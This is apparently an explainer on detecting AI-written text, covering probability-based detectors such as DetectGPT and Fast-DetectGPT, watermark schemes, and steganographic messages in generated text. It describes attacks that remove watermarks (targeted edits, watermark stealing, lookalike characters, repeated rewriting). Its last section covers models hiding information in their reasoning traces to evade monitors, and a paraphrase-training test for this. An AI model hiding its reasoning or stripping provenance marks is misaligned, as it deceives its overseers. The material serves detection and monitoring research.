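A perturbation test can also use the probability that a language model gives to a passage as its score. In 2023, Mitchell and colleagues used this score to detect ordinary model-written text, which nobody had optimized to fool or please an evaluator. Their detector, DetectGPT, relies on the observation that light rewriting usually makes a model's own text less probable under that model, while human text may become either more or less probable.

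### Rewriting, scoring and comparing

DetectGPT first hides random two-word spans until 15% of the words are missing, and a second model, T5, fills the gaps. It does this 100 times. The suspected source model then calculates the log-probability (the logarithm of the probability) of the original and of each rewrite. Finally, the detector compares them:

z(x) = (log p(x) − m) / s

Here m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the rewrites' log-probabilities. The numerator is the score drop, and dividing it by s typically raised the AUROC by about 0.02.

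The table works through two invented passages, with five rewrites each.

| Passage | Original | Rewrites | Average | Drop | s | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model-written | −180 | −186, −189, −184, −191, −185 | −187 | 7 | 2.9 | 2.4 |
| Human | −170 | −166, −175, −169, −173, −172 | −171 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.3 |

A drop of 7 in natural log probability means that the geometric mean of the rewrites' probabilities is about 1,100 times lower than the original's probability. The human passage is more probable than the model-written one, perhaps because its topic is predictable, so a test based on raw probability would misidentify the human passage as model-written.

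The average drop measures curvature only when the changes are small. Words can't change by small amounts, so Mitchell and colleagues treat the rewrites as short steps in a space of meanings. For this to work, the rewrites must read naturally. Random words make almost any passage less probable, and filling the gaps with them gave poor results. Larger versions of T5 gave better results.

DetectGPT averaged an AUROC of 0.97 on news articles written by five models with 1.5 to 20 billion parameters, while the best earlier method averaged 0.87. Those models are now several generations old.

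### Resampling each token

DetectGPT is slow because changing one word changes the probabilities of all the words after it, so the scoring model has to process every rewrite from the start. *Fast-DetectGPT* (Bao, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by keeping the original text as the context at every position and comparing each token only with other tokens that a model might have generated there. A single pass through the passage gives the probabilities of all these alternatives.

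If the same model proposes and scores the alternatives, the statistic is

F(x) = Σ (log pⱼ + Hⱼ) / √(Σ Vⱼ)

where pⱼ is the probability of the passage's j-th token given the earlier ones. Hⱼ is the entropy at that position, which is minus the average log-probability of a token drawn from the model, and Vⱼ is the variance of that log-probability. A positive score means that the passage's tokens are more probable than the model's typical choices.

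On one set of news articles, this cut computing time from about 22 hours to four minutes. It also improved accuracy. With other models used in place of the source model, the average AUROC on text from ChatGPT and GPT-4 was 0.93, compared with 0.72 for DetectGPT. Machine-written passages typically scored around 3 and human ones close to 0.

### Whether sampling is optimization

Sampled text can lean toward high probability even though the sampler doesn't search for the most probable passage. The temperature, T, determines how strongly it leans. The sampler raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At T = 1, it uses the model's probabilities unchanged. As T approaches 0, the chance that it picks the most likely token approaches 1.

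Suppose that at each of 100 positions, a model gives three possible tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. At temperature 1, the chosen tokens and the alternatives come from the same distribution, so F averages zero. At temperature 0.5, the probabilities of choosing each token become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and F averages 3.8. F is 6.9 if the most likely token is always chosen, and averages −1.0 at temperature 1.2.

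An exact sample at temperature 1 should therefore score about the same as Bao and colleagues' human text. Their 2023 setup followed that of Mitchell and colleagues, who describe sampling from the model's raw probabilities at temperature 1. Yet the machine text scored around 3, possibly because the software left out the least likely tokens. An earlier detector, *GLTR* (2019), was based on the assumption that most text generators choose mainly from the most likely words.

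A similar argument applies to DetectGPT. If T5 filled each gap exactly as the source model would, given the words on both sides, the rewrites of a temperature-1 sample would follow the same distribution as the sample itself, and the average drop would be zero. T5 fills gaps differently, so the drop partly measures the difference between the two models. Mitchell and colleagues make a related point, describing the drop as exposing a model's bias toward its own phrasing.

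In *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts*, Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida (2025) tested the effect of temperature directly. They took 2,000 human texts and had the model Llama-3.2-3B write counterparts with 37 sampling settings. They then scored the texts with Fast-DetectGPT, using the same model and its instruction-trained version. The human texts had an average perplexity of 14.3.

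| Temperature | Average perplexity | Fast-DetectGPT AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.6 | 0.95 |
| 0.7 | 4.1 | 0.94 |
| 0.9 | 11.1 | 0.87 |
| 1.1 | 612 | 0.37 |
| 1.3 | 14,476 | 0.17 |

An AUROC below 0.5 means the detector usually ranks human text as the more machine-like. The AUROC crosses 0.5 at a temperature between 0.9 and 1.1, which fits the calculation above. At temperature 1, the generated text had an average perplexity of 38, so it was less predictable than the human text. High temperatures are not a practical way to avoid detection, because the text soon becomes nonsense. But a mild penalty on repeated words, a common setting, also reduced the AUROC to 0.44.

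DetectGPT may depend less on temperature than tests of raw probability do. *DetectLLM* (2023) reports that those tests became almost perfect at low temperatures, while DetectGPT showed no clear trend.

Text sampled at temperature 1 is therefore not optimized for probability in any useful sense. At lower temperatures the sampler favours probable tokens, but only one token at a time. A large drop in probability suggests that a text was sampled at a lower temperature, or that it came from a model whose typical wording differs from the rewriter's, but it doesn't show that the text was produced by a search for a peak in probability.

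Preference training optimizes a model's weights to increase a reward for writing answers that people rate highly. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF* (Xu and Zubiaga, 2025) found that this training improved the quality of the text but also tended to make it longer, more repetitive and easier to detect. The training may concentrate a model on fewer wordings, but however narrow its preferences become, exact samples from the trained model would average zero on F if that same model scored them. The added detectability must have another source, such as a different scoring model or a lower temperature.

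### Accuracy on newer models

A tester today rarely knows which model wrote a text and often can't obtain that model's probabilities, so a different model has to score the text. *Smaller Language Models are Better Black-box Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (2023) found that small models made better substitutes than large ones.

In *DetectAnyLLM*, Fu, Guo and Li (2025) tested detectors on text from 17 models, 13 of them proprietary. Each model wrote new passages from the first 30 tokens of a human text, polished human texts, and rewrote others. The passages were roughly 100 to 200 words long. The table gives the true positive rate (TPR) at a 5% false positive rate.

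| Detector | New text, AUROC | New text, TPR | Polished, AUROC | Polished, TPR | Rewritten, AUROC | Rewritten, TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DetectGPT | 0.64 | 2.8% | 0.55 | 3.6% | 0.51 | 2.8% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.78 | 43% | 0.57 | 12% | 0.55 | 10% |
| DetectAnyLLM | 0.95 | 78% | 0.93 | 78% | 0.92 | 78% |

DetectGPT did better than chance on new text, with an AUROC of 0.64, but at the strict threshold it caught fewer machine-written passages than random guessing would.

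DetectAnyLLM starts from Fast-DetectGPT's statistic and trains the scoring model on pairs of human and machine texts to push the statistic toward 0 for human text and toward 100 for machine text. Fu and colleagues drop the usual requirement that the scorer remain similar to the original language model, so it no longer needs to predict text well. DetectAnyLLM's high accuracy is therefore only weak evidence about whether machine text naturally sits at a peak of probability.

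The two older detectors scored text with GPT-Neo-2.7B, a model from 2021. By late 2026, *SPADE* (2026) was running Fast-DetectGPT with newer pairs of models, such as Qwen3-8B and its base version. *Once a Response, Always a Response* (2026) reports average AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.90 for Fast-DetectGPT in different sets of results on recent benchmarks. In *DetectZoo* (2026), Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC on text by GPT-4o was 0.60 in one comparison, but in another it was 0.92 on news articles and 0.99 on stories. An accuracy figure for a named model therefore means little unless the reader also knows the kind of text and how the tester obtained it.

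The prompt is one source of variation. *Local Entropy Fluctuations for Black-Box LLM-Generated Text Detection* (2026) found that, on news text, machine-written passages scored closer to human ones when the model had followed an instruction, probably because a detector is usually given only the answer. If the instruction calls for an unusual angle or style, the model's choices may be probable given that instruction but improbable without it.

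Raw probability has become even less dependable. In Fu and colleagues' tests, its AUROC was 0.49 on new text and 0.43 on rewritten text, so the rewritten machine text tended to be slightly less predictable to GPT-Neo than human writing. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) likewise describes the direction of the perplexity signal as counter-intuitive for modern models. But Smirnov's *Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026) found that 74% to 98% of text from commercial models of 2025 was more predictable than the median text by a professional human writer. Whether machine text is more or less predictable than human text may depend on the scoring model and the human texts used for comparison.

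Some newer methods still use the statistic but don't rely on it alone. *FIBER* (2026) uses Fast-DetectGPT's continuous score as its main signal and combines it with evidence from other detectors. *SPADE* also tests NTS, a 2026 method that scores a passage at a high and a low temperature and uses the difference between the two scores. NTS perturbs the evaluator rather than the text.

### Edited, short and diffusion-written text

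Editing dilutes the signal. In the invented example at temperature 0.5, F averaged 3.8 over 100 tokens. If a person replaced half of those tokens with ones that average zero, F would fall to 1.9. This may partly explain why Fast-DetectGPT did so poorly on polished text, which keeps much of the human original. In 2023, Mitchell and colleagues found that DetectGPT's AUROC stayed above 0.8 when T5 replaced nearly a quarter of a machine-written text, but they knew the source model.

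Cutting the invented passage to 25 tokens would also reduce F to 1.9, because the signal grows in proportion to the number of tokens, while the random variation grows only with the square root of that number. Bao and colleagues did find that Fast-DetectGPT became steadily more accurate on longer passages. DetectGPT was less consistent, and its accuracy on GPT-4's text fell once passages exceeded 90 words. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that T5 may fill gaps less reliably when there are more than 20 at once.

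Xu and Zubiaga found that classifiers trained on labelled examples were also vulnerable to short texts, as well as to texts containing code. Detectors that need no such training were less vulnerable.

Diffusion language models don't write from left to right. They start with a row of blanks, fill them over several rounds, and can revise low-confidence words. Tarım and Onan (2025), in *Can You Detect the Difference?*, compared one such model, LLaDA, with the left-to-right model LLaMA on 500 scientific abstracts. The human abstracts had an average perplexity of 43.0 under GPT-2.

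When the models rephrased the abstracts, LLaDA's versions had an average perplexity of 44.6 and LLaMA's 18.4. When they wrote new abstracts from the titles alone, the order reversed, with 17.3 for LLaDA and 25.3 for LLaMA. Tarım and Onan conclude that diffusion text can evade detectors designed for left-to-right models. Their figures support this only for rephrasing, and even there LLaDA kept more of the original wording, so its higher perplexity may have come from the human text. They also used perplexity as a stand-in for detection and didn't run DetectGPT or its successors. Those tests would be easy to run, because the definition of F doesn't require text to be written left to right.

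### Formal and non-native writing

False positives matter most when a detector's result can lead to an accusation of cheating. Careful, formal prose is often predictable, so a detector that relies on predictability can misclassify it as machine-written. In Smirnov's tests, one trained classifier at its default threshold flagged 70% of formal student essays by native English speakers.

Subtracting the expected log-probability seems to prevent this error. Smirnov measured how often each score rated a formal human text as more machine-like than an informal one, where 0.5 means no tendency either way. The result was 0.68 for raw probability and 0.91 for a score based on how highly the model ranks each word. For Fast-DetectGPT it was 0.33, so it tended to rate the informal text as more machine-like. If a formal sentence leaves little choice about the next word, that word is very probable, but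 so are the alternatives that a model would draw in its place, so the difference between the actual and expected log-probability stays small.

The evidence on non-native speakers is less direct. Earlier research had found that detectors flagged their writing too often, and Bao and colleagues warned that Fast-DetectGPT might share the problem. Smirnov's trained classifiers separated non-native essays from the text of unfamiliar AI models quite well, with an AUROC of 0.95 to 0.99. But correcting the grammar of a non-native essay raised the estimated probability of AI authorship by 0.15 to 0.21. A student who runs their own essay through a grammar checker could therefore be more likely to be accused of using AI. All these results come from trained classifiers, and Fast-DetectGPT's false positive rate on non-native writing could be quite different.

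### Training models to avoid detection

Developers can also train a model so that its text looks less machine-written. *Stress-testing Machine Generated Text Detection* (2025) reports that fine-tuning language models toward a human writing style greatly reduced the detection rates of existing trained detectors. Such training also changes the source model, so a tester who runs a probability test with the original version is no longer scoring the text with the model that wrote it.

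*Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints* (2025) argues that a model trained only to evade detection can avoid the general signs of machine writing without arriving at the style of any real human author. To evade detection reliably, it would also have to imitate particular people. This argument supports detectors that examine style, but not tests that measure only the drop in probability.

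## Watermarked text under editing

A watermark is a pattern that the provider adds on purpose, so anyone with the key can measure it directly, whereas probability tests detect patterns that language models leave by accident. Editing weakens the watermark at a rate that depends on how the generator chose its words.

### Green lists

The best-known scheme is the green-list watermark, which Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023. *Majority Bit-Aware Watermarking for Large Language Models* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. Before choosing each token, the generator uses a secret key and the previous token to split the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, so the same token might be green after one word and red after another. It then adds a fixed amount δ to the raw output for every green token.

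If the green tokens had a total probability of M before this change, they now have

M·e^δ / (1 − M + M·e^δ)

With M = 0.5 and δ = 1.1, this is 75%. With M = 0.99, it is 99.7%, so the watermark adds almost nothing where the model has little choice. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of Newton's *Principia*, where "Mathematica" is the only right next word.

The detector needs the text and the key, but not the model. It rebuilds each list and counts the green tokens. With k green tokens out of n, Kim, An and Han (2026), in *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models with Learned Foresight and Balanced Bands*, give the score as

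z = (k − γn) / √(γ(1 − γ)n)

where γ is the green share of the vocabulary, commonly 0.25 or 0.5 according to Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues (2025), in *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models*. Text without the watermark averages zero with a standard deviation of about 1, so a threshold of 2.33 gives 1% false positives. Detectors usually count a repeated pair of context and token only once, because the repeat adds no new evidence.

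Some newer schemes avoid a lasting bias toward particular words. Claude uses a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024. In one round of the scheme, as described in *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the generator multiplies each green token's probability by 2 − q and each red token's by 1 − q, where q is the total probability of the green tokens. If q is 0.5, one round raises the green tokens' total probability to 75%. Averaged over all possible lists, each token keeps its original probability. The generator repeats this with new lists, 30 times in the paper's experiments, and each round adds less evidence than the one before.

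### How the score decays

Take a text of 200 tokens in which 75% are green, with half the vocabulary green and each list set by the previous token. The score is

z = (150 − 100) / √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 7.1

Now suppose someone replaces a random share ε of the tokens without knowing the key. A token still counts as evidence only if it and the token before it both survive, which has probability (1 − ε)². Every other token is green half the time, as in ordinary text. The expected score is therefore

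z(ε) = z(0)·(1 − ε)²

After 20% of tokens are replaced, the score averages 4.5, and a detector with a threshold of 2.33 still catches about 99% of these texts. After 50% are replaced, the score averages 1.8 and the detector catches about 29%.

If the list depends on the previous h tokens, the exponent becomes h + 1. Replacing 20% of the tokens reduces the score to 2.3 when h = 4, but only to 5.7 when the whole text uses one fixed list (h = 0).

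Deletion lowers the score less than replacement does in this calculation. A remaining token stops providing evidence when its predecessor is deleted, but the shorter text has less random variation. The exponent for h = 1 is therefore 1.5, and the score averages 5.1 after 20% deletion and 2.5 after 50%.

A longer text can make up for editing, because the score grows with the square root of the number of tokens. But a text would have to be 16 times as long to offset the replacement of half its tokens.

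The decline is gradual because each token adds a little evidence on its own. Replacing one token in 200 affects two pairs and lowers the score by about 0.07. A jailbreak suffix, by contrast, depends on its tokens in combination, so a single typo can make it fail.

### Who can see the decline

A key holder learns nothing from watching the score fall, because the formula z(ε) = z(0)·(1 − ε)² holds for any fixed text, including a human text that scored 3 by luck. Replacing 20% of the tokens removes 36% of the score on average, whether or not the text is watermarked. Since the drop is the original score multiplied by 0.36, plus random noise from the edits, the key holder does better to compare the original score with the threshold.

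Without the key, no one can track a text's watermark score as it is edited. Anthropic offers detection only in a private preview, open to organizations such as regulators, media and independent researchers (*How Claude marks AI-generated content*). *TextSeal2* (2026) cites a technical report that OpenAI published in October 2026 on its own scheme, textGrain.

A provider could also publish a key that lets anyone run the test. *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* (2023) proposes a scheme in which the generator signs a stretch of its own text and encodes the signature in the words that follow. The public can then verify the mark but can't sign new text. A public detector helps people who want to remove the mark, because they can keep editing until the test fails.

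### Undetectable watermarks

Some schemes use cryptography to prevent anyone without the key from detecting the watermark by how a passage reacts to editing. Christ, Gunn and Zamir introduced undetectable watermarks in 2023. *SoK* (2024), a survey of watermarking, defines them by comparing two situations. In one, a testing program can query two copies of the original model. In the other, it can query the original and the watermarked version. The program may choose each prompt based on earlier answers. The watermark is undetectable if every efficient program outputs "watermarked" almost equally often in both situations, with a difference that shrinks extremely fast as the key gets longer.

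A perturbation test is one of these programs. It can rewrite a passage, compute how probable each version is under the original model, and apply any threshold. If it flagged watermarked passages noticeably more often than unmarked passages from the same model, the watermark would not meet the definition. The test may still flag both kinds of passage as model-written, since the guarantee covers only differences caused by the watermark.

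The guarantee holds only against efficient programs, because someone with unlimited computing power could try every key. It also rests on unproven assumptions. Christ, Gunn and Zamir's scheme assumes, like most of cryptography, that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The scheme seeds its later random choices with an unpredictable stretch of the response, so the same seed almost never recurs. A green list set by the previous token recurs whenever that token does, which creates a pattern an outsider can detect. *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata* (2025) points out that any scheme that distorts the model's output, including green lists, is detectable in this sense.

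When the seed comes from a long stretch of text, changing one word in that stretch prevents the detector from rebuilding the seed. Christ and Gunn addressed this in 2024 with pseudorandom codes, strings of bits that look random without the key but that a key holder can recognize even after errors. In one version, the key is a secret set of checks, each of which tests whether the bits at a few positions in the string add up to an even number. The generator uses these strings, with some noise added, to make its random choices.

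Suppose each check covers five bits, and noise and editing together flip 10% of the bits. A check then passes with probability (1 + 0.8⁵)/2, or 66%, compared with 50% for unrelated text. Out of 1,000 independent checks, about 664 pass instead of 500, a difference of ten standard deviations. Checks that cover fewer bits survive more errors but are easier to discover without the key. Kim, Kim and Kim (2026), in *CORE-BREW*, describe this tension between robustness and indistinguishability as inherent to these codes. A watermark can therefore become gradually harder for the key holder to detect while remaining undetectable to everyone else. *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (2026) gives a similar guarantee against testers who choose their prompts adaptively.

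### Black-box tests of a deployed watermark

For weaker schemes, an outsider can look for word preferences that recur after the same context. In a 2025 test by Gloaguen and colleagues, a model copies a sentence that ends in a chosen run of digits and then picks one of four words. The test pairs each of ten sentence openings with each of nine runs of digits. If a run of digits shifts the choice in the same direction across many openings, that suggests a watermark. The test detected SynthID-Text on models that the researchers had watermarked themselves.

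In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) tested Claude Fable 5.1 for the watermark that Anthropic says it carries. None of the ten configurations detected one, although one was uninformative because the model's choices barely varied.

One possible reason is that SynthID-Text, to avoid repetition, samples without the watermark when a context has already occurred. If the software also counts contexts in the prompt, asking the model to copy a run of digits turns off the watermark where the test measures it. On a small Qwen model, counting prompt contexts reduced the test statistic from 9 to 1, the same value as for the unwatermarked model. Whether Claude's software works this way is unknown.

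Desyatirikov then wrote each number with spaces between the digits and asked the model to remove the spaces, which creates a context that isn't in the prompt. The nine numbers each had 40 digits and differed only in the last digit. Fable's preference for one word varied by 0.57 across the nine numbers, compared with 0.07 and 0.12 for two related models that were presumably not watermarked at the time.

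The result was still inconclusive under the rules Desyatirikov had set in advance. Fable refused 44% of the requests, and refused some digits much more often than others. An unwatermarked Qwen model also varied by 0.59 in a similar test, so the size of the shift is weak evidence. Stronger evidence came later, when Anthropic added watermarks to the two related models and one of them developed a shift of the same size and pattern, with no refusals.

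These tests examine a model and don't show whether a particular passage came from it. *Rethinking LLM Watermark Detection in Black-Box Settings* (2026) proposes a test for single passages, in which an auditor compares the passage with watermarked and unwatermarked output from the model. The auditor doesn't need the key, but the provider has to let the auditor turn the watermark on and off.

### Measured robustness

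In *MarkTune*, Zhao, Wu and Block (2025) edited 200-token news passages from Qwen3-4B and tested whether detectors still recognized them. The table gives the percentage of passages detected at a 1% false positive rate. The first scheme is a green list in the stronger of two settings. Gumbel-max uses keyed random numbers to pick each token. MarkTune, their own scheme, trains the model to raise the detector's score, which puts the watermark in the model's weights. Its text is therefore closer to an optimized artifact than other watermarked text is.

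| Watermark | No edits | 20% deleted | 50% deleted | 20% replaced | 50% replaced | Mild paraphrase | Strong paraphrase | Translated and back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | 100 | 75 | 8 | 83 | 11 | 37 | 4 | 55 |
| Gumbel-max | 98 | 95 | 16 | 92 | 35 | 75 | 15 | 85 |
| SynthID-Text | 99 | 89 | 9 | 85 | 18 | 58 | 7 | 82 |
| MarkTune | 96 | 48 | 7 | 55 | 11 | 85 | 25 | 86 |

The green list did somewhat worse than the 99% and 29% predicted in the worked example for 20% and 50% replacement. The model had less choice of tokens in some real passages than in others, so some passages start with a much weaker mark. In the table, MarkTune's text lost the most when 20% of the tokens changed but held up best under paraphrase, so training for a high detection score didn't make it uniformly fragile.

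Paraphrasing removes more of the watermark than moderate random editing and does less harm to the text. Zhao and colleagues found that deleting or replacing random words made passages much less fluent. Results for paraphrasing depend heavily on the set-up. After paraphrasing news texts from a Llama model, Feng and colleagues still detected 86% of those with green-list watermarks and 91% of those with SynthID-Text watermarks. They scored 300 tokens instead of 200, and their paraphraser changed either the wording or the order, but not both at once.

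In *ClockMark*, Qiu, Fang and Chang (2026) compared 13 watermarks that also carry a message, such as a user's identity. After 10% of the tokens were deleted, detection of QuantileMark fell from 96% to 50%, while ClockMark's stayed above 99%. ClockMark bases each choice on one previous token and, unlike many schemes, keeps marking text when a context repeats.

Replacing tokens did more damage than deleting them, as the calculation predicts. With 30% of tokens edited, ClockMark's detection rate was 96% after deletion and 70% after replacement. The rates for another scheme, BiMark, were 74% and 23%. In the experiments of Zhao and colleagues, however, deletion did slightly more damage to the green list than replacement at 20%. They replaced words with dictionary synonyms, and if some of the selected words had none, the text would have changed by less than the stated 20%.

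Reading the message in a watermark is harder than detecting the watermark. ClockMark recovered 97.9% of the bits after 10% of the text was deleted. If errors were independent, it would recover all 32 bits of an identity in only about half of the texts.

### Edits aimed at the scheme

Someone who knows how the watermark works can weaken it with fewer edits than random editing would need. If the list depends on the previous token, replacing every second token changes one token in every adjacent pair. This lowers the expected score to zero, compared with 1.8 when the same number of replacements are made at random.

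An attacker who knows the green lists can lower the score with fewer edits. Feng and colleagues describe watermark stealing, in which an attacker infers the lists by querying the model. Lists that depend on longer contexts take more queries to infer. In the 200-token example, an attacker making random replacements needs to change about 85 tokens to bring the average score down to 2.33. An attacker who knows the lists needs to change only about 27, because they can replace green tokens with red ones. Each of these replacements removes one green token and, by changing the next token's list, another quarter of one on average.

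An attack can change the tokens a detector receives without visibly changing the text. Feng and colleagues replaced 30% of eligible characters with lookalikes from other alphabets, such as a Cyrillic "а" for a Latin "a". Detection of their own watermark fell to 34%, but returned to 100% when both the generator and the detector converted lookalikes to a standard form before computing the lists.

### Unlimited rewriting

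In 2023, Hanlin Zhang and colleagues argued that no watermark can survive an attacker who keeps rewriting. Their attack doesn't require the key or any knowledge of the scheme, but it assumes that the attacker can judge whether a new version answers the prompt as well as the original did. It also assumes that the attacker can make random changes that often preserve quality and that, when repeated, can lead from any good answer to nearly any other.

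The attack then works as follows:

1. Make a random change to the text.
2. Keep the new version if it is at least as good as the original, and otherwise go back to the previous one.
3. Repeat until the text has become an almost random choice from all the good answers.

At that point the text no longer depends on the original. A detector with few false positives must reject most good answers that the watermarked model didn't write, so it will almost certainly reject the edited text too. In the worked example, four rounds that each replace a random 20% of the tokens reduce the average score from 7.1 to 4.5, then 2.9, 1.9 and 1.2.

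Judging quality is often easier than writing a good answer, so the attacker may need only a weaker model than the one that produced the text. The assumption about random changes is easier to dispute. If small changes that preserve quality can't turn one plot into another, a watermark in the choice of plot would survive any amount of rewording. The attacker would then need a model that can make larger changes without spoiling the story.

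The argument also sets no limit on the effort spent editing, so it doesn't show that a few quick edits remove a watermark. In the measurements above, they often don't. Anthropic likewise says light editing probably won't completely remove Claude's watermark but replacing every word will, and it questions whether text rewritten so completely still counts as AI-generated.

### Watermarks made to break

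One disadvantage of a robust watermark is that someone can change "safe" to "unsafe" in a marked text, and the detector will still attribute the text to the model. Feng and colleagues call this piggyback spoofing. Their scheme, Cocktail, counters it by adding a second watermark that breaks easily.

Both watermarks use green lists, but with different keys and contexts. The robust list depends on the previous token, so one edit affects only two pairs. The fragile list depends on all the text so far, so one edit changes the list for every later token. If someone replaces ten random tokens out of 200, the first replacement falls on average at about the 18th token, so the text loses more than 90% of the fragile evidence. The robust score falls by only about a tenth.

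The detector checks the robust score first. If that score is low, it reports "no watermark". If that score is high, it uses the fragile score to choose between "intact" and "tampered". The order matters because a low fragile score alone could mean either that someone edited the text or that it never had a watermark.

Feng and colleagues tested Cocktail, a watermark that combines a robust signal with a fragile one, on texts with 5% to 10% of their tokens replaced and on texts that a language model had edited to reverse their sentiment. Cocktail flagged 89.5% to 100% of them, with 1% false alarms, while no single-signal watermark flagged more than 23.1%. Making the fragile signal stronger weakens the robust one. In one setting, detection after paraphrase was 92% when the fragile signal got a quarter as many rounds as the robust one, and 82% when both got the same number.

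A fragile mark also needs a clear rule for what counts as a change. An earlier scheme, Bileve, signs the exact tokens the model produced. But a detector that retokenizes the finished text may split some words differently, which made verification fail on 91% of unedited texts in Feng and colleagues' tests. Cocktail instead uses a standard form of the visible text, so copying a text or swapping in lookalike characters doesn't trigger a false alarm.

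Cocktail is worst at detecting edits near the end of a text. If someone changes the 190th of 200 tokens, about 95% of the fragile evidence remains and the detector will probably classify the text as intact. Feng and colleagues suggest scoring the last part of the text separately but leave this for later work.

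## Steganographic text under paraphrase

A watermark weakens gradually as someone edits the text, but a hidden message can become unreadable after one word changes. The intended reader notices at once, while an outsider without the decoder sees only slightly different ordinary prose and has no score that would show the damage. Paraphrasing can therefore destroy a hidden message without revealing that it existed. A tester can instead look for the message by measuring how much the text helps the intended reader.

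### How few edits destroy a message

Many recent schemes hide the message in a language model's choices among plausible next words. The recipient runs the same model over the text to recover those choices. Each choice depends on all the words before it, so if someone replaces the tenth word, the recipient's model makes different predictions from the eleventh onward, and the rest of the message is lost. The fragile half of the Cocktail watermark breaks for the same reason.

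*Robust Steganography from Large Language Models* (Perry, Gupte and colleagues, 2025) describes a censor who controls the channel and lightly rewords everything that passes through it. This destroys hidden messages but keeps the visible meaning. The main limit on the censor is that heavy rewording would anger ordinary users.

In *STEAD*, Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured the damage by generating 512-token texts, then replacing 10% of the tokens, inserting three and deleting three. They compared Discop, an existing scheme that writes from left to right, with their own, STEAD, which uses a diffusion language model and repairs damaged tokens as it decodes. The table also includes tests without edits and one of the schemes by Perry and colleagues.

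| Scheme | Error correction | Edits | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discop | None | None | 95.5% to 97.5% of messages |
| STEAD | Built in | None | 99.5% of messages |
| Discop | Each bit repeated 20 times | 10% replaced, 3 inserted, 3 deleted | 2.6% of bits |
| STEAD | Built in | 10% replaced, 3 inserted, 3 deleted | 83.4% of bits |
| Watermark-based scheme | Built in | Up to 20% of the text | About 90% or more |

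A rough calculation explains Discop's result. With 57 random edits in 512 tokens, the first edit falls on average at about the ninth token, so less than 2% of the text comes before it. Repeating each bit doesn't help much, because the copies after the first edit are unreadable too. A few messages fail even without edits, because the recipient's software sometimes splits the text into different tokens from the sender's.

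Error correction leaves less room for the hidden message. In the test with edits, STEAD's messages averaged 24 bits, enough for about three letters, in a text of several hundred words. Its proof of perfect recovery covers only about one changed token in 512. Beyond that, recovery declined gradually in the experiments. When Qi and colleagues replaced a tenth of the words with synonyms, STEAD still recovered more than 80% of the bits, while the ordinary schemes recovered almost nothing.

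Perry and colleagues also built a scheme that stores the message in the text's meaning instead of its exact words. It withstood changes to up to half the text. A hidden message is therefore fragile only if the sender didn't prepare for editing, just as an adversarial image is sturdier when the attacker prepares for noise.

### What perfect secrecy rules out

If the decoder is the evaluator and the score is the share of the message recovered, Discop's score drops by about 0.97 under these edits. Only someone with the decoder can calculate this drop. An outsider has to use another score, such as the text's probability under a language model.

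*A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (Yan, Chu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two definitions of security. The information-theoretic definition compares the probability distribution of steganographic texts with that of ordinary texts, usually by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the distributions are identical. The complexity-theoretic definition, like that of undetectable watermarks, requires only that no efficient program can tell the texts apart. One of the survey's comparisons covers six provably secure schemes, four of which, including Discop, leave the model's distribution unchanged at every step.

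If the divergence is zero, hidden-message texts and ordinary texts have the same distribution, and no test of the text alone can tell them apart. Their score drops also have the same distribution, so the true positive rate equals the false positive rate at every threshold, and the AUROC is 0.5. Using more perturbed copies or a better language model does not change this.

A small divergence also limits the test. With the divergence measured in natural logarithms, a standard inequality gives

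true positive rate − false positive rate ≤ √(KL/2)

If the divergence between whole texts is 0.02, for example, a test's detection rate and false positive rate can differ by at most 10 percentage points. A test with 1% false positives could then catch at most 11% of the texts with hidden messages.

Working systems usually draw their random choices from a pseudorandom generator, so they meet only the complexity-theoretic definition. Qi and colleagues trained three kinds of detector to separate STEAD's texts from ordinary output by the same model. The detectors' error rates were between 49% and 51%, no better than guessing.

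These guarantees compare the text only with one model's ordinary output, so the text may still look model-written, which would be suspicious in a letter that a person supposedly wrote. For the reasoning that AI models write before they answer, it isn't even clear which texts count as ordinary. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* that collecting a sample of innocent reasoning is circular, because a tester would already need to know which reasoning hides nothing.

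### Training on paraphrased reasoning

A model's written reasoning, or trace, lets developers check how it reached an answer. In principle, a model could hide part of its reasoning in the trace, for instance by using the choice between a bulleted and a numbered list to encode information that it reads back later. If the hidden part helps the model solve problems, the model should solve fewer of them when that part is removed, and a tester can measure this drop without knowing the code.

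Fabien Roger, a researcher at Anthropic, ran such a test in 2025. He took 10,000 traces from an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet that had led to correct answers to math problems, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet paraphrase them under rules that standardized the style. He then trained one copy of the base model (Claude 3.7 Sonnet before its reasoning training) on the paraphrased traces and another on the originals, and compared the two on MATH, a collection of competition problems.

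The model trained on the original traces and the model trained on paraphrases had very close accuracy. If the wording or layout of the original traces had carried useful information that the paraphraser removed, the model trained on paraphrases should have done worse.

Roger chose training over a more direct test, in which a paraphraser rewrites each paragraph while the model is still reasoning. In early trials, the paraphrasing seemed to distract the model, which could lower its accuracy even if it hid nothing.

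Several variations gave similar results:

- When the paraphraser handled each trace in separate pieces, the style became less consistent and accuracy fell slightly.
- Weaker base models scored much lower overall, but about the same on paraphrased traces as on originals.
- Models trained on empty traces, or on counting from 1 to 3,000 before answering, did poorly. The content of the reasoning therefore mattered, and not just the extra computation that a long trace allows.

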